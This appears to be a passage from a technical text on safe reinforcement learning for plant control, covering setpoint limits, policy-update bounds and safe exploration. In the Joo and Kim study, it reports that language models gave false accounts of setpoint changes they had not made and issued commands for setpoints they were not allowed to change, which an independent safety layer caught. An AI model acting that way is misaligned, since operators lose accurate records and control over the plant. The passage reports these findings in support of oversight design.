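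A minimum wait between moves can have a similar effect. With a 20-minute wait and moves of 0.5%, the policy can make six moves in 2 hours, which add 3% steam and 2.4 °C. But the policy may then have to wait 20 minutes to respond to an upset.

These calculations assume that the temperature settles after a move. A liquid level may never settle, because it keeps rising as long as more liquid enters the tank than leaves it. Suppose a level is 10 percentage points below its limit, and each 1% of excess feed raises it by 2 points an hour. A single increase of 0.5% then brings the level to its limit in 10 hours. If the policy adds 0.5% every 5 minutes, the level rises by n(n + 1)/24 points in n intervals, so it reaches the limit after 75 minutes.

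The limit for this tank has to cover the size of the excess multiplied by how long it lasts. The tank can take 5 percent-hours, so an excess of 2% may last at most 2.5 hours. A cap of 3.75% per 2 hours would not protect the tank, because an excess of 3.75% uses up the margin in 80 minutes.

Joo and Kim (2026) tested a similar set of limits in *Narrow and Deep*, on a live air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. They used language models instead of policies trained on the plant to change its setpoints and reach a target temperature or humidity. A safety layer enforced absolute, step, hourly and cumulative limits, along with a minimum wait. It refused commands that broke any of these rules instead of clipping them.

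The safety layer received 61 commands in 14 runs and refused 25. Fifteen of those were for setpoints the model was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the step limit. This fits the column example, where moves that are each acceptably small can add up to a dangerous change.

The cumulative limit also restricted useful control. In the temperature runs, the models had to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. The limit allowed the supply-air setpoint to change by up to 3 °C, which could warm the chamber by only about 0.5 °C. The models still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs, including the humidity runs.

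### Penalties on movement

Model predictive control restrains movement by giving it a cost. Badgwell and Qin (2002) describe an objective that typically penalises predicted errors and movement of the control inputs, subject to constraints. A common form is

J = Σ (target − predicted measurement)² + λ Σ (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)².

The controller chooses the planned moves that minimise J. Engineers call the second term move suppression. A larger λ produces smaller moves but slower correction of errors.

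Reinforcement learning can subtract the same term from the reward. *HOFLON* (2025) does this in a controller that starts up a polymer reactor and switches it between products. Every 30 minutes, the controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The squared change in each has its own penalty.

A movement penalty cannot replace a hard limit. If the value network greatly overestimates an untried setpoint, the expected gain can outweigh the penalty. A squared penalty also favours gradual change. Raising the steam by 12% in one move incurs a penalty of 144λ, while doing it in 24 moves of 0.5% incurs only 6λ. The penalty therefore does little to prevent the slow rise that the period cap is meant to stop.

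The weight λ is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of the rest of the reward. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) adjusts λ automatically, raising it when a measure of the latest move exceeds a threshold and lowering it otherwise. Engineers can derive the threshold from the equipment's rate limits, but a move can still exceed the threshold while λ is adapting.

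Some controllers also smooth their output directly. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) does this to control slug flow, in which plugs of liquid and gas alternate in a pipe. Each valve command is 80% the newly calculated value and 20% the previous command. With this blending and a movement penalty, the root-mean-square change in the input was 0.021. Blending alone is a weak safeguard because a proposed jump of 10% would still become an immediate jump of 8%.

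A predictive controller recalculates its whole plan at every step, so the plan can change abruptly from one step to the next. *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024) penalizes differences between successive release schedules in a flood controller for reservoirs. For a learned policy, the nearest equivalent is a bound on how far each update may change the policy.

### Controllers that choose changes in setpoints

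If a policy outputs a change to the setpoint instead of a new setpoint, the size of each move is easy to cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) describes a controller that changes pump speeds in fixed increments, tested on two water networks of very different size. The controller cannot change a pump's speed by more than one increment at a time, so it needs many decisions to reach a distant speed.

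In Durkin and colleagues' simulated polymer reactor, each action was a change to the initiator feed and the coolant temperature, made every 30 minutes. They kept the feed between 0 and 2.5 kg an hour and the temperature between 300 and 350 K. They trained policies offline on runs of proportional-integral controllers with random tunings. On a scale where the worst of those runs scored 0 and the best 100, an implicit Q-learning policy averaged 92, compared with 44.5 for the original runs and 39.5 for behaviour cloning. This shows that a policy can control a difficult process through increments, but the gain can't be attributed to them because the behaviour-cloning policy used them too.

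*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) uses a policy to tune an operating recipe for a simulated batch reactor. Such recipes often consist only of ramps and constant holds, so limiting a ramp's slope limits every setpoint change along it. In simulation, the method approached the performance of optimal controllers.

### Effects on learning

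When the limiter changes a proposed setpoint, the replay buffer should store the setpoint that was executed. Suppose the policy proposes raising the column's steam from 50% to 60%, but the limiter sends 50.5%. The temperature barely changes, so storing 60% would train the value network to rate 60% as harmless. Engineers may not notice the error until they loosen the limit.

The record of executed setpoints should come from the control system itself. Joo and Kim found that in at least four of their 14 runs, the language models reported setpoint changes they had not made. The safety layer read back each value after writing it, which gave a reliable record.

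*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of recording corrected actions on a simulated drone. One correction method was projection, which, like clipping, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. With projection, storing the executed action helped, but storing the proposed action with a penalty for needing correction worked even better, because the policy learned to need fewer corrections.

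The record of a penalised proposal reflects both the policy and the limiter, so it becomes misleading when staff change the limits. The control system can log both the proposed and executed actions, learn the plant's response from the executed action, and use the penalty only to discourage proposals outside the limits.

The state must also include the current setpoint. If each move is capped at 0.5 percentage points, a proposal of 52% becomes 50.5% when the current setpoint is 50%, but 51.5% when it is 51%. Without the current setpoint in the state, the same measurements and proposal appear to produce different results for no reason. Durkin and colleagues included the current initiator feed and coolant temperature to avoid this. A period cap also requires the recent history of setpoints, and a minimum wait requires the time since the last move.

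Clipping also removes part of the training signal. Once a proposal exceeds the cap, making it slightly larger or smaller does not change the executed move, so the gradient through the limiter is zero. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, replace clipping with a smooth function:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + R × z/√(1 + z²).

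Here z is the network's raw output, and R is the smaller of the cap per move and the distance to the absolute bound in the direction of the move. With R = 0.5%, an output of z = 1 gives a move of 0.35%. Larger outputs give moves that approach 0.5% but never reach it, so the gradient never becomes exactly zero.

Liao and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on four simulated robots with tight move limits. In all eight cases, training that ignored the clipping scored lower than training that accounted for it, by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of nearly four. The smooth function did better than both.

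Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection also makes the policy try actions at the limit too often. If the column's policy usually proposes large moves, most of the recorded changes will be exactly 0.5%, with few smaller ones for comparison.

Noisy data make small differences between setpoints slow to evaluate, as Evolutionary Operation on the column showed. Narrow absolute bounds restrict the policy to these small differences, but a cap on the size of each move still allows wider comparisons, because the policy can reach a distant setpoint in small steps and stay there.

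### Lag, oscillation and recovery

A cap per move can also make control worse by delaying corrections. Suppose the column's policy responds to a disturbance by requesting a steam setpoint that swings smoothly between 44% and 56% every 2 hours. A cap of 0.5% per decision limits the setpoint to moving 6% an hour, so it swings only between 47% and 53% and peaks about 20 minutes later than requested.

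That lag adds to the 10-minute dead time, so a correction may arrive when the temperature is already moving the other way and push it further in that direction. Larger requested swings produce more lag, up to 30 minutes here, so a loop that settles after a small disturbance may keep oscillating after a large one. Engineers should test the policy and limiter together, with large upsets as well as ordinary noise.

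If a controller keeps accumulating error while a limit restricts its output, it will continue to push the output in the same direction after the error is gone. The controllers that supplied Durkin and colleagues' training data stopped accumulating error when an output reached its bound. A learned policy that receives accumulated error as an input may need similar protection.

A limit can also block recovery. Suppose a feed upset would raise the column's temperature by 8 °C. Keeping it within its 3 °C margin requires a steam cut of 6.25%, but a period cap of 3.75% in both directions allows only 3 °C of cooling, so the temperature would end up 2 °C over its limit. In the tank, a policy that raises the feed by 0.5% every 5 minutes for 55 minutes has used only 5.5 of the 10 points, but if it can lower the feed only at the same rate, the level will still pass the limit.

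These examples are reasons to set looser limits in the safe direction. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) allows this by giving each change in a control input separate lower and upper limits. On the column, plant staff could keep the caps on steam increases but allow cuts of 5% per decision, with no period cap on cuts. The 6.25% cut would then take only two decisions. In the reactor studied by Durkin and colleagues, a runaway reaction starts at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above the temperature setpoints, so the limit should be looser for cooling than for heating.

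However, the safe direction depends on which constraint is closest. Cutting steam protects the column from overheating but may leave the product impure, so the steam setpoint still needs an absolute lower bound.

Unequal limits also bias random trials. If a policy proposes increases and cuts of 2% equally often, caps of 0.5% on increases and 5% on cuts will lower the steam by an average of 0.75% per decision. Engineers can avoid this by limiting trial moves to 0.5% in both directions and allowing larger cuts only for recovery.

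## Limits on how far each update may change the policy

A limiter restricts the setpoints that reach the plant, but a single update can still change the policy's behaviour in every state. Engineers can also limit each update so that the new policy stays close to the last one. This makes updates safe only if small changes in the policy always cause small changes in plant performance.

In the hypothetical heated tank, a small change in the heater settings can make the temperature unstable. Suppose an update moves the controller's two estimates from a = 0.89 and b = 0.55 to a = 0.91 and b = 0.45. Both versions set the heater to 2 at the setpoint of 10 degrees, and their settings differ by only 0.04 at 10.1 degrees. Under the old version, each temperature error is 82% as large as the one before, so a disturbance dies away. Under the new version, each error is 122% as large as the one before,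 so an error of 0.1 degrees grows past 1 degree within 12 steps.

### The performance-difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exact formula for the effect of changing a policy. It uses the advantage of an action,

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s),

where V_π(s) is the average value of the actions that policy π takes in state s. An action with a positive advantage is better than π's usual choice. For any old policy π and new policy π′, the performance-difference lemma states that

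J(π′) − J(π) = [1/(1 − γ)] × E[A_π(s, a)],

where J is a policy's expected discounted total reward. The average E covers the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, with later visits discounted. In words, the change in performance is the sum of the gains and losses from the new policy's individual decisions, measured with the old policy's values.

*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a version of the lemma for a plant that runs indefinitely, in which the change in average reward per decision equals the average advantage. On the distillation column, an update that saves 2 units a day over 288 decisions has an average advantage of about 0.007 units.

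Engineers have data only from the states that the old policy visits. Suppose a new column policy has an advantage of 0.01 units per decision in normal states and −0.5 units in hot ones. Under the old policy, only 0.1% of decisions fall in hot states, so engineers using its records would predict a saving of 2.7 units a day. But the new policy runs the column hotter, so 5% of its decisions fall in hot states and it costs an extra 4.5 units a day.

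### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's solution was to mix a little of the new policy into the old one:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s).

At each decision, the plant follows the candidate π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. With a small α, the plant mostly visits the same states as before, so predictions from old data remain roughly valid. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, of its average advantage in any single state. Then

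J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] × [Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term is the predicted gain, and the second accounts for the change in visited states. If Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement. Under a slightly looser form of the bound, the guaranteed improvement is largest at α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4ε).

Since Ā cannot exceed ε, α is at most 0.25% when γ = 0.99. On the column, this limit is less than one decision a day, and α reaches it only if the candidate is equally good in every state. If ε is ten times Ā, the candidate can make about one decision every two weeks. Kakade and Langford's own rule uses the largest possible ε. For a candidate with a predicted gain of 2% of the maximum possible performance, it allows one decision in 2 million, or about one every 19 years. They also report that the bound can be exact for a plant with two states, so improving on the rule would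 require knowing more about the plant.

Mixing also applies the candidate's actions in isolation. The column might receive the candidate's steam setpoint for 5 minutes and then return to the old one before the temperature responds. Engineers learn little from such brief changes about how the candidate would perform if it ran all day. The algorithm also assumes that engineers can restart the process from a chosen range of states, which is not possible on a working plant.

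Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) notes that the original guarantees apply when the algorithm can store a separate value for each state, or nearly so. The paper extends the method to approximate values, but its computable bound applies to an approximate performance gap instead of the true one.

### Trust regions

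Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) limits the difference between successive policies instead of mixing them. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become less alike. If two policies choose setpoints from normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²).

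The theory behind TRPO gives the bound

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] × D_max.

Here L(π′) is the new policy's predicted performance, calculated from the states that the old policy visits. D_max is the largest divergence in any state, and ε is now the largest size of any single action's advantage. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty factor is

4 × 1 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600.

A typical limit on the divergence is 0.01, which makes the penalty 396. The predicted gain from so small a change cannot exceed about 14, so the bound does not rule out a large loss. Even for the most favourable change, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the divergence is below about 0.000013. If the column's policy varies its steam setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a divergence of 0.01 lets the average setpoint move by 0.07 points, while a divergence of 0.000013 lets it move by 0.0025 points.

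In practice, TRPO also limits the average divergence over visited states, not the largest. If hot states make up 0.1% of the data and the policy changes only there, a limit of 0.01 on the average allows a divergence of 10 in those states. The steam setpoint could then move by 2.2 points when the column is close to its limit.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds the plant's constraints. Each update maximises the predicted reward within the trust region while keeping the predicted total of constraint costs below a cap. These predictions also use the states that the old policy visits, so the new policy can exceed the cap. CPO's bound on the excess is

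√(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the divergence limit. ε_C is the largest size of the new policy's average advantage in any state, calculated from constraint costs instead of rewards. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is 1,400. If each decision counts as at most one violation, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so this guarantee is empty too. *CUP* (2022) derives a more general bound of this kind for constrained learning, with separate terms for the change in one-step value errors and the shift in visited states.

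Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler relative of TRPO. It compares the new and old probabilities of an action, using their ratio w, and maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)A).

Suppose c = 0.2, the column's policy chooses 51% steam one time in five, and that action has a positive advantage. Raising its probability from 20% to 24% improves the objective, but raising it further brings no additional improvement. Clipping does not strictly enforce this limit, because an update made for one state can also change the network's actions in others. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) still uses this clipping to fine-tune robot policies.

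These methods are still useful heuristics. They keep the policy near actions for which the value network has data, and they spread a large change over many updates, which leaves more time to notice a problem. But each update starts from the latest policy, so small changes can accumulate. At 0.07 points a night, the column's steam setpoint could move by 3.75 points in 53 nights and use up the 3 °C margin.

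### Simpler brakes

Engineers can also slow the policy's drift by lowering the learning rate or training for fewer steps, as the team at the algae pond in Almería did by capping the number of training passes each night. Both methods limit the change in the network's parameters, but the same parameter change can have almost no effect on one action and a large effect on another.

Engineers can check an update more directly by running the old and new policies on the same stored states and comparing their setpoints. For the column, they could include plenty of hot states in the test and reject any update that changes a setpoint by more than 0.5 points. This would catch the 2.2-point change that an average can hide. It would miss the heated tank's instability, which came from a difference of 0.04 in the heater setting, so engineers would also need to simulate the controller and plant together.

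Another brake penalises the policy for leaving the recorded actions. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, trained policies offline to maximise

Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²,

where a is the recorded action. They removed the penalty during fine-tuning because their simulated robots had to cope with faulty actuators. A similar problem can arise on a plant. If a valve delivers only 90% of the requested flow, a policy that controls it directly must request 55.6% to get 50%. If the records contain only requests between 48% and 52%, the penalty discourages the necessary correction.

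A third option is to penalise distance from the offline-trained policy and gradually remove the penalty. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) maximises the estimated value minus β times the KL divergence from the offline policy, and reduces β to zero over a fixed period. Unlike TRPO's limit, this penalty is always measured from the same policy, so it restrains the total drift while it lasts. In the ideal case, the new policy is found by multiplying each action's probability under the offline policy by exp(Q/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

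Suppose the column's offline policy chooses 50% steam nine times in ten and 52% otherwise, and the network's value estimate for 52% is one unit higher. The new policy then chooses 52% about 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. The penalty therefore slows a mistaken change only if β is large compared with the error in the estimated values.

Cho and colleagues show that, while the policy stays close to the offline one, the value network's average error changes at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence between the two policies. They assume that small policy changes cause only proportionally small changes in the states visited. That assumption excludes cases where a change in a rarely visited state has large later consequences, which matter most for plant safety. They present the result as an explanation of why the method helps, not as a guarantee that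 it will.

### Why performance often drops when online training starts

Performance often falls sharply soon after a policy starts learning online. *Cal-QL* attributes one cause to conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the recorded data. This can push a policy's estimated value far below its actual return. When online training starts, a worse action with a realistic estimate can then look like an improvement.

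Suppose the column's usual 50% steam setting is worth 100 units, but offline training has lowered the network's estimate of it to 60. The policy tries 53%, which is worth 80, and the network learns roughly that value. Since 80 is more than 60, the policy switches to 53% and performance falls. Performance recovers only after further data raise the estimate for 50%. In the *Cal-QL* experiments, performance recovered while the estimates rose to a realistic scale.

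The remedy, calibration, keeps the policy's estimated value at or above the value of a reference policy μ, usually the one that produced the records:

E[Q(s, a)] ≥ V_μ(s) for every recorded state s,

where the average is over the learned policy's actions. Conservative Q-learning includes a penalty that pushes down Q(s, a) for those actions. Cal-QL replaces that term with max(Q(s, a), V_μ(s)), a change of one line of code. Once an estimate falls to the reference value, the penalty stops pushing it lower.

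If the column's old controller was worth 95, the estimate for 50% steam should now stay at 95 or above. The 53% setting, worth 80, no longer looks attractive. A setting worth 97 might still replace 50% steam, but the loss would be only 3 units instead of 20. In practice, a neural network may not keep its estimates at or above the old controller's value in every state.

*Cal-QL* could estimate the reference value by adding up the rewards that followed each recorded moment, because its tasks ended. A column runs continuously, so engineers would have to cut the sum off at some point or train another network to estimate the rest. Fouling would also make the reference value of 95 out of date, so the penalty would no longer correct overestimates that fall between the column's current value and 95.

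Later work suggests that low estimates are only part of the explanation. Cho and colleagues found that performance often collapsed when they removed the offline records from online training. Changing the learning rate, batch size, network size or number of updates per step did not reliably prevent this, nor did collecting online data before the first update. Adjusting the strength of Cal-QL's penalty helped on two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. Slowing changes in the value network did not prevent the collapse, and several measures of error in its estimates did not predict it.

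*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) links the collapse instead to continued imitation training after the offline data is discarded, when the policy can imitate only its own recent behaviour. Resetting the training algorithm's internal averages did not restore performance in any of six such cases. The causes probably differ between algorithms, so a remedy for one may not work for another. Operators can at least keep a plant's old records in the replay buffer, as was done for the algae pond.

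Even a temporary drop in performance could last a long time on a plant. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports 24 simulated runs from 2026 in which performance took a median of 12,000 steps, and at most 38,000, to return to its earlier level. At the column's 288 decisions a day, the median is 42 days and the maximum is 132. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

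### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests of fine-tuning methods use simulated benchmarks, mainly robot arms, walking robots and mazes. These tests can show that a method is unreliable, but success on them is weak evidence that it would be safe on a plant.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which kind of restraint works best. If the offline policy performs better than the average of its training records, they recommend staying close to the policy. If the records are better, they recommend replaying them during online training. If the two are about equal, either choice should work. They tested this on 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline training method. Their prediction was right in 45 cases and the opposite of the result in 3. In the other 15, they predicted a difference and found none,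 or the reverse.

The rule did much better when one source was clearly stronger. It was right in 24 of the 32 cases where the policy was better and 19 of the 23 where the records were better, but in only 2 of the 8 where they were about equal. A policy that improves on a well-run column by 2% would probably belong to this last group.

Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, tested fine-tuning in 12 simulated environments. Instead of using the standard datasets, a learning agent collected its own data, trained offline on it and then continued training online. The data and training budgets differed from those in the earlier work, so the study was not an exact replication. Fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning lowered the average score in almost every environment. On a one-legged hopping robot, performance dropped sharply at first and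 exceeded its starting level only near the end of a longer run of a million steps.

Cal-QL raised the average score in 12 of 24 cases, but its policies often started from a low level. In one kitchen task, fine-tuning lowered the score by 64% with one dataset and 82% with another. The simulated robot received a reward only at the moment it completed part of the task. When Su and colleagues instead rewarded it at each step for everything completed so far, the first loss shrank to 42% and the second became a gain of 10%. A column's operating cost provides feedback every 5 minutes, which may make learning easier than in the kitchen task, although noise and delays in that feedback still make it difficult.

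Cho and colleagues tested their fading penalty on six robot and maze tasks without replaying the offline records. The penalty greatly reduced the early collapses, and the final success rate averaged 96%, compared with 84% for the next-best method and 69% for Cal-QL. Keeping the penalty at full strength also protected the policy early on but sometimes limited later improvement. The method did not help when the offline policy was almost useless. In a harder maze, performance ended below its starting level.

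These results depended on tuning a plant could not easily repeat. Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task. The penalty took 40,000 to 160,000 steps to fade, or about 5 to 18 months of column decisions. They did not test hard safety constraints or a system that changes over time. On a fouling column, a penalty for leaving the original policy would also discourage some of the changes the policy needs.

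Methods related to PPO can start more smoothly. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* describes tests from 2026 in which two methods that learn only from the current policy's data improved steadily on four simulated tasks, while FQL first dropped to near 35% success before recovering. Patil and colleagues note that learning only from current data takes much longer. The column produces little data, so its controller might have to either learn slowly or reuse older data, with a greater risk of a drop.

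Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance during fine-tuning could improve, stall or get worse, even with the same algorithm and settings. Halving the learning rate on a simulated swimming robot did not remove this variation. They therefore prepared 16 offline policies for each task and chose which one to train further as results came in. Their method extrapolates each policy's recent performance trend and selects the policy with the best plausible future score.

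On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best result available from any of the 16 policies, this method averaged 82.3. Fine-tuning one policy chosen at random averaged 64.3, and dividing the training equally among all 16 averaged 63.1. The best policy without fine-tuning averaged 28.6, so these tasks left much more room for improvement than a well-run plant would.

Each test used a million steps, which would take about nine and a half years on the column. Bozkurt and colleagues also scored each method by the best policy it found. They did not count the losses from worse policies along the way, which a plant would incur.

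## Trying new actions without breaking constraints

A policy that only repeats its usual actions cannot learn what a different action would do. If the distillation column has only run at 50% steam, the network's estimate for 53% is a guess, and more days at 50% will not correct it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the records don't cover what a new policy would do, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

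Many reinforcement learning algorithms fill this gap by sometimes acting at random. If the column held a random setpoint between the absolute bounds of 35% and 65% for the 2-hour settling time, it would break the temperature limit whenever the setpoint was above 53.75%, or in 37.5% of trials. Random changes every 5 minutes would be less dangerous because the temperature responds too slowly to follow them, but for the same reason they would reveal little about running at a different setpoint.

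### Optimism for reward and pessimism for constraints

A model can give each action a range of plausible results instead of a single estimate. If μ is the estimate and σ is its uncertainty, the range runs from a lower confidence bound, μ − βσ, to an upper confidence bound, μ + βσ. A larger β gives a wider range. The usual rule for safe exploration takes the favourable end of the range for the reward r and the unfavourable end for a constrained measurement c:

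choose the action a with the highest μ_r(a) + βσ_r(a), among those with μ_c(a) + βσ_c(a) ≤ limit.

The controller uses an optimistic estimate of each action's reward, so it tries actions that might beat the usual one. If such an action does worse, the plant loses a little money and the new data lower the estimate. Breaking a constraint can do lasting damage, so the controller uses the worst plausible value when it checks constraints.

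Suppose more steam lets the column make more product. At 50% steam the column runs at 87 °C, and its limit is 90 °C. Each extra 1% of steam probably adds 0.8 °C, but the data allow anything from 0.4 to 1.2 °C. The controller has three settings to choose from:

| Steam | Daily earnings (plausible range) | Temperature (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 (99.5 to 100.5) | 87.0 °C |
| 51% | 101 (99 to 103) | 87.8 °C (87.4 to 88.2) |
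| 53% | 103 (99 to 107) | 89.4 °C (88.2 to 90.6) |

The 53% setting is the most promising, and its expected temperature is below the limit. But the temperature could reach 90.6 °C, so the controller rejects that setting. Of the other two, 51% could earn up to 103 and 50% only 100.5, so the controller runs the column at 51%. If it used the lowest estimates of earnings instead, it would compare 99 for 51% with 99.5 for 50% and stay at 50%.

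Running at 51% also provides evidence about the temperature at 53%. If the new data narrow the estimated effect of 1% more steam to between 0.65 and 0.95 °C, the highest plausible temperature at 53% falls to 89.85 °C and the controller may try that setting. This assumes that temperature rises roughly linearly with steam. If temperature rose more steeply above 52%, trials at 51% would not reveal it.

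### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this kind of step-by-step expansion into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth curve to noisy data and gives wider ranges farther from the data. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a number L, the steepest rate at which the result can change. For an upper temperature limit, SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that is already certified satisfies

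u(x) + L × |x′ − x| ≤ limit,

where u(x) is the highest plausible temperature at x.

If engineers know that raising steam by one percentage point never adds more than 1 °C, a reading of 87 °C at 50% steam means that every setting up to 53% will stay within the 90 °C limit. A measurement of 89.4 °C at 53% then extends the safe range to 53.6%, and a measurement of 89.88 °C at 53.6% extends it to 53.72%. The steps shrink as the range approaches 53.75%, the setting at which the temperature actually reaches 90 °C. If repeated measurements can establish the temperature only to within 0.2 °C, the expansion stops at about 53.5%.

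In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting from two groups of certified settings: those that could still be the best and those whose results could certify new settings. Sui and colleagues compared it with an ordinary optimistic method, which picks the setting with the highest upper bound whether or not it is certified, and the optimistic method did not stay safe in their experiments.

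"Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes" proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every SafeOpt trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. The best reachable setting may not be the best overall. If a pump vibrates dangerously between 60% and 70% of full speed, a search that starts at 50% can never certify 80% as safe, however well the pump runs there.

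The proof also assumes that one trial does not affect the next, so each trial on the column would have to last at least the 2-hour settling time. That allows at most 12 trials a day. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller, starting from parameters known to be safe. The same approach could tune a PID loop on a plant, but it is practical only for a few parameters, and a neural-network policy has thousands.

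### OptPess-LP and DOPE

When each action affects later states, the algorithm has to choose between whole policies instead of single settings. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes OptPess-LP, which does this for processes with a finite number of states and actions. It divides operation into episodes and caps the expected constraint cost of each episode at τ. It also needs a policy, such as the incumbent, whose cost c₀ is known and below τ.

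OptPess-LP calculates an uncertainty for each action in each state, proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the records contain that action in that state. It adds one multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated reward, as an exploration bonus, and another to the estimated cost, as a penalty. An action with four examples therefore gets half the bonus and penalty of an action with one.

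The algorithm runs the known policy until its penalised cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. It then considers every policy whose penalised cost is at most τ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy it runs exceeds the cap. The total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound on this loss is larger when c₀ is close to τ, so learning is slower on a plant that already runs near its limit.

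In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found it so pessimistic that it kept running the known policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second form of optimism by planning with the most favourable model of the process that fits the data. That model could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE sets its cost penalty large enough to cover the possible difference between the model and the real process.

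Bura and colleagues proved that every policy DOPE runs stays within the cap with probability at least 1 − 5δ. DOPE's bound on lost reward is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of the square root of the number of states. They simulated a video buffer in which the controller had to prevent interruptions while limiting its use of a fast, expensive connection. DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within the cap, but DOPE started to improve much sooner. An algorithm without pessimism about constraints learned fastest but exceeded the cap.

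These proofs require far more data than a plant can provide. With S states, A actions and H decisions per episode, DOPE first runs the known policy for a number of episodes that grows as

S²AH⁴/(τ − c₀)².

Suppose the column has 10 temperature bands, 5 steam settings and 2-hour episodes of 24 decisions. The cap is an average of one 5-minute interval above the limit per episode, and the incumbent averages 0.2. Even if we ignore the formula's constants and logarithms, DOPE would run the incumbent for about 260 million episodes, or 59,000 years. The rule is still useful on a plant if the uncertainty estimates shrink faster, but the guarantee is then weaker.

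### How BCOOLER chose its actions

BCOOLER applied a version of this rule to real cooling plants. Luo and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights and data order. Each network predicted average energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so BCOOLER used their standard deviation to measure uncertainty.

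Every 5 minutes, BCOOLER chose its setpoints in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied the constraints on actions, most of them close to the current settings.
2. It discarded any combination for which μ_c + ασ_c exceeded the limit on a measurement, with α = 1.
3. In 95% of cases, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E, a pessimistic estimate of energy use.
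4. In the other 5%, it chose at random, favouring combinations with a low μ_E − ασ_E, an optimistic estimate.

For example, suppose the supply water may not exceed 45°F. A combination with a predicted maximum of 44.7°F and a spread of 0.5°F fails because the sum is 45.2°F. Two other combinations pass. The first is predicted to use 500 kW with a spread of 5 kW, and the second 495 kW with a spread of 20 kW. The usual rule adds the spread to the predicted power, giving 505 and 515 kW, and picks the first. The exploration rule subtracts the spread, giving 495 and 475 kW, and favours the second.

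This was more cautious than being optimistic about energy at every decision. Luo and colleagues wanted a policy that was conservative enough to work well after training on old records but still explored enough to produce informative new ones. BCOOLER would have explored about 14 times on a day when it was in control. If no combination passed the constraint check, the rule-based controller took over.

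One standard deviation is a small safety margin. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed and the spread reflected their size correctly, a combination exactly at the cutoff would break the limit 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the measurement limits because they could not guarantee in advance that those limits would hold.

The column would also need longer trials. Its controller would have to hold an exploratory setpoint for about 2 hours, whereas most of BCOOLER's actions required planning only 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

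### SOOPER

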